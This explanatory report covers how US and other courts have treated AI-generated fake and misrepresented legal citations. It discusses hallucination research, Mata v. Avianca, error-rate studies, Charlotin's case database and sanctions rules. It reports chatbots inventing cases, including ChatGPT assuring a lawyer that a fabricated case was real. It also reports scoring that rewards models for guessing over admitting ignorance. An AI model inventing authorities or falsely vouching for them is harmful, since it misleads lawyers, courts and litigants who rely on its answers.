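# How courts and tribunals have treated AI-generated assertions and citations

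## What is an AI-generated assertion in court, and which existing rules apply to it?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are generative AI that users can converse with. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawyers, people conducting their own cases, expert witnesses and some judges have used generative AI for work that ends up in court files, and some of the output has been wrong. The best-known errors are fabricated citations, which refer to cases, statutes or quotations that do not exist. Courts often call these "hallucinations". A less obvious error is the misrepresented authority, a real case or statute cited for something it does not support.

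Courts have mostly dealt with errors in AI-generated assertions under rules that predate chatbots. Those rules place duties on people, so it helps to sort the assertions by who vouches for them.

A lawyer or self-represented litigant ("pro se" in US courts) who signs a brief vouches for what it says about the law and the facts. A judge who gives reasons for a ruling vouches for them by virtue of the office. The ruling binds the parties even if a chatbot supplied a false premise, until the judge corrects it or a higher court vacates (cancels) it. AI output offered as evidence is harder to handle. If a party offers a chatbot's estimate of a house's value, that party (the proponent) wants the court to believe the output itself, but no person has sworn to it, so somebody has to supply a reason for trusting it.

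Different rules can therefore apply to the same chatbot-generated sentence, depending on which document it appears in. If a brief contains a false summary of a statute, the lawyer is responsible for it. In a judgment, the same error is a ground of appeal, and in an expert's report it may be a reason to exclude the expert.

### How a language model invents a case

A chatbot generates text with a language model, a program fitted to an enormous body of writing so that it can produce likely continuations of whatever text it receives. Legal citations are easy to continue because they follow a fixed form. For example, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" consists of two parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model fitted to text full of such strings can produce another in perfect form,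 even if no such case exists. *Varghese* never existed, and the federal judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that its citation leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of such errors. Models learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so a model can get it right only if the training text contained it, preferably often. Kalai and colleagues show that, after the first stage of training, a model should get wrong at least about the share of such arbitrary facts that appeared exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Their examples are birthdays and dissertation titles, but the volume and page that go with a case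 name look like the same kind of fact, and most decisions come up less often than the famous ones.

The proof uses the generator as a classifier. Given an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, the classifier labels a statement "valid" if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. The model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misclassifying these statements. When nothing in the data separates the true pairing from the false ones, the model classifies poorly and therefore generates errors. Kalai and colleagues warn against blaming the word-by-word "autocomplete" method, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. They also don't think fabrication is inevitable, because a program that answered "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list would never invent anything.

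Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring explains why finished chatbots do not say "I don't know" more often. Most tests that developers use give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so training towards high scores rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.9.

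When a lawyer asks for cases supporting a weak argument, the right answer may be that there are none. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) found in *LegalCiteBench* that models without search rarely recovered the authorities a US court had relied on, and usually supplied specific wrong ones. Newer models can do much better on some material. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, the best models almost never cited a non-existent statute section from memory. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about precedents, because statute sections may be easier to cite correctly than case reports.

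### What a search step fixes

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a database for documents relevant to the question and passes their text, with the question, to the language model, which uses both to write its answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. If the database holds only genuine decisions and the system links its citations to them, invented cases should become much rarer.

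An AI tool can cite a real case and still be wrong about what it says. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case with a real citation, but another judge had written it, and the tool's own summary pointed to a third judge. Magesh and colleagues call an answer "misgrounded" when it cites a source that does not support it. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invention because they are harder to spot. Anyone can check in a minute whether a case exists, but they have to read it to find out whether it supports a claim.

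Some errors come from the search. Retrieval systems generally look for similar wording, but a passage that closely matches a question can come from the wrong state or from a decision that a later court overruled. Other errors come from the writing step. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes models that receive the correct legal material and still distort or overgeneralise it. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, add that a fault may arise from the interaction of the two steps, which makes it difficult to diagnose. Sometimes the right document is missing. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models a passage from a court opinion and a list of possible holdings that left out the correct one but included "none of these". Most models still picked a holding.

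### *Mata v. Avianca*

*Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made fabricated citations notorious, contained both kinds of error and left an unusually full record of who did what. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions, lists earlier incidents from the spring of 2023 in Brazil, Australia, England and Maine.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the suit as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs claims from international flights. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. Steven Schwartz did the research, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers because Schwartz had no right to practise in that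 court. Their firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, and Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a "super search engine".

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue the point, and it produced general statements but no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law", to "show me specific holdings" and to "show me more cases", and it generated some each time. He had only excerpts of these decisions when he quoted from them. LoDuca checked the document for style, read none of the authorities, and on 1 March signed it under penalty of perjury.

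Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the argument. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and neither lawyer withdrew anything. The court's own search also failed, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was going away. On 25 April LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted, with ChatGPT's text attached as if it were the decisions.

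The attachments had judges' names and docket numbers, but reading them showed that they were not genuine. *Varghese* begins as a claim for one man's wrongful death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. A second invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent. Some of the authorities cited in *Varghese* are real but have nothing to do with the point at issue.

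On 4 May the court issued a show-cause order, which requires someone to explain why they should not be sanctioned. A sanction is a penalty for misconduct in a case, ranging from a reprimand to dismissal. Schwartz did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May. He attached screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. The output was that the case was real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main US legal databases. In his affidavit, he said he had relied on this assurance. In June he said instead that he had asked only after the show-cause order, when he already suspected the answer. If so, the question could not have served as a check before filing, because the court already had the filing and the attachments. Even an earlier question would have been a poor check, because the answer came from the same source as the citation.

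Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had made no inquiry into the papers he signed and had lied about the vacation. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet, and had then described ChatGPT as a "supplement" to his research when it was practically his only source. On 22 June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to send letters about the sanctions to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He added that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April. This limits what the case stands for, because the finding of bad faith rests heavily on what the lawyers did after the first warning and much less on the original mistake.

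### What a false precedent costs

In the adversarial system, the parties find the law and argue about it, and the judge chooses between their arguments. Judges and their clerks can look up a case, as Castel did, but they cannot repeat the research behind every filing, so they start by assuming that a cited case exists. In common-law countries, an earlier decision is a source of law, so an invented appellate decision amounts to an invented rule.

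When a lawyer cites invented cases, the opposing party spends hours searching for them. The client may lose the benefit of a genuine argument that the lawyer never looked for, and the court has less time for other cases. Castel adds that invented opinions harm the judges named as their authors and the companies whose conduct they falsely describe. He also sees harm to the standing of rulings generally, since a future litigant might defy a real ruling by claiming to doubt that it is authentic.

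Fake cases also spread by accident. The lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm listed three of them in the table of authorities in the first version of their brief, then caught the mistake. Castel attached the *Varghese* text to his order with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis still added it as searchable text, with live links to other fake cases. Both replaced the text with an image within a few days.

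### The rules that courts reached for

US lawyers work under state rules of professional conduct. The duty of competence requires the knowledge, skill and preparation that the matter reasonably calls for, and a lawyer who files research without reading it would struggle to meet that standard, with or without AI. The duty of candour concerns honesty towards the court, and New York's version forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a tribunal or leave a material one uncorrected. A lawyer who sincerely believed on 1 March that *Varghese* was a real case had arguably not yet broken this rule, because it covers only knowing violations.

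Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure does not depend on knowledge in the same way. *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) treats the signature as central to the rule. Whoever signs a filing, lawyer or not, certifies after reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Being wrong about the law does not in itself violate the rule, but a non-existent opinion cannot count as existing law. The certification continues for as long as the signer relies on the filing. If the other side asks for sanctions, the signer has 21 days to withdraw the filing. There is no such grace period when a court acts on its own initiative, so the federal appeals court covering New York requires bad faith before a judge may impose sanctions that way. Any sanction must be limited to what deters repetition.

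Beyond the written rules, courts have inherent power to punish abuse of their own process. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court called this power potent and said courts must therefore use it with restraint. Sanctions under it also generally require bad faith. Castel named it as an alternative basis for the *Mata* sanctions.

None of these rules governs a judge's own reasons. A party who objects to those reasons can request reconsideration or appeal, and codes of judicial conduct apply to the judge personally.

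Evidence is subject to separate tests, including authentication, which requires the proponent to show that an item is what they say it is. The federal threshold is low, requiring only enough proof for a reasonable jury to agree. A printout can therefore be authenticated as ChatGPT's output even if its contents are false. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), written in connection with a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence, treats the problem with machine learning as one of reliability, not authenticity.

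Rule 702 governs the reliability of expert testimony. The party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Lawyers often call this the *Daubert* test, after a 1993 Supreme Court case. An expert who took a figure from a chatbot must defend the method that produced it, but may be unable to describe that method.

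Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts exclude it, with many exceptions, chiefly because the opposing party cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The federal definition covers only statements by persons, so an output that no human composed usually falls outside the rule. The same concern still applies to that output. Opposing counsel can question an appraiser under oath about how she reached a valuation and observe how she answers, but a language model cannot take an oath, and any explanation it gives when prompted is also unsworn.

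## How often do AI tools get the law wrong, and how often do the errors reach a court?

Published error rates for AI tools on legal questions range from about 1% to 88%. Part of that range reflects real improvement, since the highest rates are also the oldest. The rest comes from differences in what testers counted. Depending on the study, a "hallucination" can be an invented citation, a wrong answer, or a long answer with one unsupported sentence.

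### Tests of the tools

In 2024 Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots questions about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that they found hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, with other models in between. Those figures come from an early generation of models and no longer describe what chatbot users get.

Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial research tools that use retrieval. They registered their method in advance so that they could not adjust it to suit the results. They put just over 200 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4 for comparison. The three legal products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, although vendors had marketed some of these tools as hallucination-free. That range includes wrong statements of law and answers whose cited sources did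 not support them, as well as invented cases.

Writers still quote the 17% to 33% range in 2026. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products tested appear to be older versions. The range should therefore not be taken as the current error rate of Westlaw or Lexis, but that doesn't mean the current versions are safe to file from. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025.

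Das and colleagues tested newer models in an August 2026 study. They compared eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models, on 317 questions with expert-validated answers. Some questions covered the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) and others a national civil code in French. The researchers examined each answer claim by claim. The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its answers on the GDPR and 8% of those on the civil code. Systems built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did so in up to 48% of answers.

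The same results look much better when counted claim by claim. Only 1.5% of the best system's claims about the GDPR were bad, and 1.2% of its claims about the civil code. Das and colleagues also found more errors on questions written from the standpoint of a citizen or a civil officer than on those written from a legal expert's. Errors were especially common on questions that contained a false assumption. The benchmark had only 13 such questions, but a separate set of 142 handwritten questions showed the same pattern. This is a problem for people without lawyers, who are more likely to start from a mistaken idea of the law.

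*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT produces false case citations, the error that made *Mata* notorious. The researchers gave the same 92 requests to draft legal documents to eight successive ChatGPT models, each once the default for free users. The requests resembled filings in which courts had found fabricated citations. The researchers then looked up more than 8,000 case citations from the drafts in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name.

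Liu and colleagues found that about 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These figures are minimums because the researchers did not count real cases cited for the wrong point as false.

Error rates for invented citations have fallen from one in four for an older model to between one in eighty and one in fifteen for newer ones, and the strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these. The evidence of improvement is weaker for answers that misstate or overstate the law. Das and colleagues found rates of 8% to 20%, lower than the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found, but the two studies asked different questions about different bodies of law and scored the answers differently, so the ranges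 cannot show a trend.

### From an error rate to a flawed brief

A brief cites many authorities, and one false citation is enough to bring its author before a judge. If each of n citations independently has probability p of being false, the chance that all are genuine is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is false is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 30 citations, that chance is about 26% at an error rate of 1% and about 3% at an error rate of 0.1%. The table also applies the formula to the rates that Liu and colleagues measured.

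| Chance that any one citation is false | At least one false in 10 citations | At least one false in 30 citations |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (GPT-3.5) | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 49% | 87% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 12% | 31% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

The 26% figure wrongly assumes that errors within a brief are independent of each other. A model that has no genuine authority for a weak argument is likely to invent several cases for it, while a brief on a familiar point may contain no invented cases. Suppose the 1% average comes entirely from one brief in ten, in which each citation has a 10% chance of being false. With 30 citations, that brief has a 96% chance of containing at least one fake, and the other nine contain none. The average chance that a brief contains a fake is then just under 10%, not 26%.

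Das and colleagues' data show this bunching of errors on a small scale. Their best system made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR. At an error rate of 1.5% per claim, independent errors would have affected about 24% of its answers, but they found errors in 20%. Half of the 30 flawed answers contained more than one bad claim.

The formula also describes unchecked output. If a lawyer checks every citation and catches 19 out of 20 fakes, a 1% error rate falls to 0.05%, and the chance that a 30-citation brief still contains a fake falls to about 1.5%. Most model upgrades would reduce the risk less. But checking is getting harder. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document than GPT-3.5 did and draw them from less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited in more than 500 later decisions, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105.

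Liu and colleagues also tested whether another AI system could do the checking, mostly on excerpts from appellate briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022. They planted errors in half of those excerpts and gave AI agents access to legal databases and web search. An agent running GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

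Real filings would probably produce a worse ratio of true to false alarms, because errors are much rarer in them than in the test set, where half the excerpts are faulty. The planted fakes were also easy to catch because they cited series of law reports that do not exist, whereas the citation for *Varghese* used a real series. An agent also cannot check sources it has no access to. CourtListener lacked 132 of the genuine citations in the test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models, flagged 66% of those as false.

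### What Charlotin's database counts

Nearly everyone relies on Charlotin's database for the number of errors that reach a court. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began it in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

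Charlotin lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material hallucinated by AI, and gave the matter more than a passing reference. He excludes cases in which only an opponent alleged this, but he includes some rulings in which a judge may have used AI, even though this is unconfirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

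Each entry in Charlotin's list is one decision, however many errors it deals with. The entry for *Mata*, for example, records ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. An entry also does not mean that the court punished anyone. Of the fifty newest entries as of 8 May 2026, 19 record a warning among the outcomes, and several others record only a show-cause order.

The total rose from 129 cases in 12 countries in May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, 2025) to 712 by 29 December, and courts issued about 90% of those decisions that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). The list held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, when Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded it in October 2026. Robert's figure of 2,334, from 23 November 2026, is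 the latest.

Although a running total can only rise, the quarterly counts have been falling. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. Even so, the four figures add up to 1,390, compared with fewer than 950 for all the years before 2026.

Recent quarters will look better than they should until Charlotin has found all their decisions. When his list stood at 2,203 cases, Demir noted that 1,264 were from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years. The list had only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions after the year ended. That many late additions could close much of the gap between the first quarter and the third, though probably not the gap between the third and the fourth.

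The barrister Matthew Lee reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that his separate tracker for the United Kingdom reached 100 cases in October 2026. He includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so his total is broader than a count of findings by judges.

### Who gets caught, and for what

Vaquill attributed 885 of the US entries (59%) to self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) to lawyers, with a handful for experts, judges and others. The number involving lawyers rose sharply only in 2025, well after *Mata* became notorious. Vaquill found 4 such entries for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October.

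Fabricated material is the most common error. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) ranked fabricated citations as the most frequent error in the entries up to mid-December 2025, and misrepresented precedents were also frequent. Of Charlotin's fifty rows from the spring of 2026, 42 list something fabricated, 15 a misrepresented authority and 12 a false quotation. Some rows list all three.

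Only one of those fifty rows records misrepresentation alone, though the tests suggest that it is not rare for AI tools to misrepresent real cases. This is probably because a non-existent case alerts the opponent or the judge to problems in the filing. When they cannot find one cited case, they read the other citations closely and find further errors. A brief that cites only real cases does not prompt that scrutiny, and if it misdescribes one, the court may attribute the error to ordinary bad advocacy and never mention AI.

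The entries are weak evidence of which tools are at fault. Of Vaquill's 587 entries for US lawyers, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" and 117 name one. About 57 of those name ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 name Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) likewise found that those caught were most often using chatbots. This doesn't show that chatbots make more errors per citation, because they may simply be the most widely used tools. Lawyers in trouble also have a reason to name a respected research product, because relying on one looks more excusable.

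The fullest account of which lawyers get caught is Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025). She took the US entries involving lawyers or paralegals from June 2023 to 7 October 2025, removed a duplicate and two mislabelled cases, and read the orders in the remaining 114. She then looked up each firm's size. The 114 cases involved 129 firms or government offices, because some parties had lawyers from more than one.

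Solo practitioners made up 50.4% of the 129, and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The plaintiff's side submitted the faulty filing in 64 cases and the defendant's side in 35. Another 15 cases, such as bankruptcy and probate matters, fitted neither label. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four cases within 30 days.

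Pfefferkorn acknowledges that she sometimes had to guess that a lawyer practised alone, for instance from a firm name like "Law Office of Jane Smith", and that leaving out expert witnesses removed some prominent incidents. She also points out that the same download contained 160 US cases involving self-represented litigants, more than the total for lawyers.

The 90% figure cannot show that small firms are more careless unless we also know how much litigation they handle. Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, and if such firms filed 90% of all briefs, they would be no more prone to the error than anyone else. Her suggested causes, heavy caseloads and thin support staff, are plausible, and large firms may also catch more of their errors before filing. But the sample cannot be used to tell whether these explanations account for the figure or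 whether there are simply many small firms.

### What the count leaves out

Charlotin can list a false citation only if the filer misses it, somebody else notices it, the judge writes about it, and he finds what the judge wrote. But the parties may settle before anyone checks the brief. A judge who has already decided to reject an argument can ignore the authorities cited for it, and a false citation discussed at a hearing may never appear in a written decision.

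Robert reports that Charlotin's coverage of the United States is particularly strong because information from its courts is more accessible. The United States accounted for 68% of the October list, and some unknown part of that share reflects this easier access. Other countries may have few entries because their lawyers are careful or because their courts do not publish their rulings.

The larger gap is the lack of a count of AI-assisted filings, without which no one can say how often they contain hallucinations. As a substitute, Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 recorded US cases with the roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about 2.4 per 100,000. Clio sells software to law firms, so it has an interest in a reassuring figure. The bigger problem is that many of the 40 million cases could not have produced an AI-fabricated citation,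 either because they will have ended without anyone filing a brief that cites precedent or because no one used AI in them.

Cohen-Sasson (2026) provides a better clue in *The New Pro Se*, a study of 2.8 million US federal civil filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025. Because he could not observe who used AI, he scored the text of complaints on three features associated with AI writing, and set the threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT's release. Among later complaints that self-represented plaintiffs had written without a court's standard form, a net 13.9% looked AI-drafted. That sample covered only civil rights and "other statutory" cases.

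After ChatGPT's release, self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 federal civil suits a quarter. If AI drafted even one in ten of their complaints, it drafted about 7,000 by September 2025. Pfefferkorn's download, made a few days later, had 160 entries for self-represented litigants, covering every kind of filing in US state and federal courts. On this rough estimate, AI had probably drafted dozens of complaints for each recorded case.

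That ratio could mean that most of the AI-drafted complaints contained no false citation, which is possible because a complaint mainly sets out facts, or that many did and nobody recorded it. A researcher could find out by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had challenged it. Until somebody does that on a large scale, the database gives only a minimum number of incidents, not a rate. Charlotin told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but his data cannot establish it.

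### Why cases multiplied while models improved

The number of false citations reaching courts grew in 2025, even though the default chatbot invented far fewer cases than in 2023. The simplest explanation is that many more people were using AI to write about law. If a model's error rate falls to a fifth of what it was and people generate ten times as many citations with it, the number of false citations doubles.

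There is good evidence that the use of AI for legal work grew. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share of federal civil plaintiffs rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. The share had been nearly flat before the release, then climbed by about three percentage points a year. He does not claim that AI caused the increase, but he also found that many complaints now read like AI output, so AI probably had some part in it.

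Better detection must also account for some of the growth. After *Mata*, judges and opposing lawyers knew what a fabricated citation looked like, and publicity around the database brought Charlotin referrals. The database's late start is only a limited explanation, because published decisions stay searchable and he could look for older ones. After eighteen months of collecting, he had still found only 18 US decisions from 2023 and 2024 combined that involved lawyers. Courts did write many more such decisions in 2025, but the entries don't show how much of the increase came from judges starting to look for fabricated citations.

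The evidence that lawyers check less is mostly anecdotal. Liu and colleagues cite several lawyers who told courts that they had lacked the time to check. Checking may also decline as tools improve. If a tool gets 1% of citations wrong, a lawyer who checks a 30-citation brief will find no errors about 74% of the time. After a few clean briefs, checking starts to feel like wasted effort, and the lawyer may skip it on a brief that contains a fake citation. This is a sensible guess, but nobody has measured it in law firms.

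All three explanations have been harder to defend since the counts began to fall. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating", citing Charlotin's figure of 239 US cases involving lawyers. In June, Liu and colleagues concluded that the trend would not correct itself as models improved. The quarterly figures since then are the first real evidence against that prediction. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and regards hallucination as mostly a technical issue.

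His explanation seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-5.1 invented more citations than GPT-4o, but the timing may reconcile them. Decisions come months after the filings they concern (in *Mata*, from 1 March to 22 June), so many decisions from early 2026 concern documents drafted with 2025 models. Liu and colleagues' experiment included no model newer than GPT-5.1, and the decline came later, when people had newer tools.

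But a fall in written decisions could also mean that judges have tired of writing them. A fabricated citation was news in 2023, but by 2026 a busy judge might just strike the brief or disregard the argument. The types of error in future entries should help show which explanation is right. If better models are responsible, fabricated cases should become a smaller share of the entries and misrepresented cases a larger share, because a search step removes fabrications more reliably than misrepresentations. If judges are just writing less, there is no obvious reason for the mix to change.

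## What must a lawyer in the United States check, and how do courts set the penalty?

Before signing a filing in a US court, a lawyer must read every authority in it and confirm that each one exists and supports the point. Between February and June 2026, federal appeals courts in three regions spelled out this duty under existing law in opinions on AI errors. The federal appeals court in New York had already derived the duty from Rule 11 in *Park v. Kim* (2024), as the Florida appeals judge Rothstein-Youakim (2026) points out in *Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association*.

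A lawyer's duty to check a brief is the same whatever tool the lawyer used, if any. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a bad brief, not by using AI to research or draft it. A quotation made up by an associate would be just as much of a breach. Lawyers must check that the cases they cite exist and that their quotations, descriptions of what a court decided, and statements about the evidence are accurate.

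### *Fletcher*, *Whiting* and *Farris*

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a lawyer misquoted the law while appealing a sanction. A trial judge in Texas had ordered Shawn Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 for suing over an identity theft without investigating first. The appeal succeeded, but Chief Judge Elrod (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in the reply brief, which Jaffer's colleague Heather Hersh had signed. The brief said one earlier decision had reversed a sanction when it had actually affirmed it.

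Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". When the judges asked which versions, she named several legal databases. The judges read the case summaries in those databases and found none of the false quotations. Two of the sources she named were generative AI products. She did not admit using AI until the judges asked her directly, and then said it had merely helped her organise arguments and shorten paragraphs. Elrod did not believe her, concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief and that Hersh had not checked it, and fined her $2,500. The court relied on its inherent power and on Rule 46(c) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which allows discipline for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar".

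In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact across the briefs for three appeals. The court ordered the lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to produce every authority they had cited and to say who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the citations. They gave no explanation and replied that the order was void because the clerk had signed it instead of a judge. Bush therefore never established whether AI had produced the citations, but he did not need to in order to penalize the lawyers. He fined each of them $15,000 under Appellate Rule 38, which covers frivolous appeals, and the court's inherent power. He also ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for all three appeals and twice its court costs.

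Steven Howe, the lawyer in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), behaved much better. The court had appointed him at public expense to appeal a drug offender's sentence. His main brief arrived in a file named "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Westlaw's AI product. It contained three quotations that did not appear in the real authorities he cited for them. Howe also said that the court in one precedent had reversed a kind of sentence increase that it had in fact upheld.

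Howe answered the show-cause order on time. He explained that a member of staff had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to get a first draft, that he had worked on the draft for six hours, and that he had failed to verify it properly. No one had disciplined him in 40 years of practice. The judges appreciated his candour and did not fine him, but they removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. They penalised him even though the cases were real, because the quotations were false and the arguments misleading. They based their decision on a lawyer's duties of competence, candour and supervision, and the refusal of pay on the statute that funds appointed lawyers.

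### Where carelessness is enough

Trial judges have mostly punished fabricated citations under Rule 11. That rule governs filings in federal trial courts, so appeals courts have had to rely on other sources of authority. These differ in how much fault they require and in what they allow a court to do.

| Legal basis | Fault the court must find | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 (federal trial courts) | No reasonable inquiry; in New York's federal circuit, bad faith if the judge acts without a motion | Fines, fees, training, referral, up to what deters repetition |
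| Appellate Rule 38 | A frivolous appeal; intent is irrelevant | The opponent's fees and other losses, and single or double costs |
| Appellate Rule 46 | Conduct unbecoming a lawyer, or breach of a court rule | Fines, suspension, disbarment |
| Inherent power | Bad faith, or conduct equivalent to it | Fines, fees, removal from the case, suspension, contempt |

In *Whiting*, Bush held that an appeal can be frivolous because of how the lawyers argued it, even if better arguments might have won. Otherwise judges would have to construct the best case for the losing side before they could call its appeal frivolous. Intent does not matter under Rule 38, so citing fake cases was enough. But that rule only lets a court award damages and costs to the other side. To impose a fine as well, Bush had to use inherent power, which required him to find bad faith.

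His test for bad faith had three parts: the case lacked merit, the lawyers knew or should have known this, and they had an improper motive. He found the motive in their attempt to force a result that the law did not allow, and added that they had refused to explain themselves. The refusal makes *Whiting* an easy case. Without it, the reasoning would cover almost anyone who cites an invented precedent, since they all seek a result based on law that does not exist. If later judges apply the test to lawyers who were merely careless, the bad-faith requirement will have little effect.

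If a lawyer files an unchecked AI draft and admits it the same day they are caught, an appeals court could make the lawyer pay the opponent's fees under Rule 38 or impose a fine under Rule 46. It should not be able to use its inherent power, which requires bad faith rather than carelessness. If the lawyer lies about the draft, the court can easily find bad faith and use any of these powers. A lawyer's answer to the show-cause order can therefore affect which penalties are legally possible, as well as how severe a penalty the judge thinks fair.

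State appeals courts can often punish a lawyer without finding bad faith. Florida's appellate rules let a court punish any violation of the rules, and Rothstein-Youakim quotes an earlier Florida decision that even negligent violations can justify sanctions. The lawyer in her case, Kenneth Keefe, had breached the rule that briefs must cite "appropriate authorities". By signing, he had also certified that there were good grounds for what he filed, and she considered that certification false. California doesn't require bad faith either. In *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025), the California Court of Appeal treated the filing of fabricated quotations as an unreasonable violation.

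### What raises or lowers the penalty

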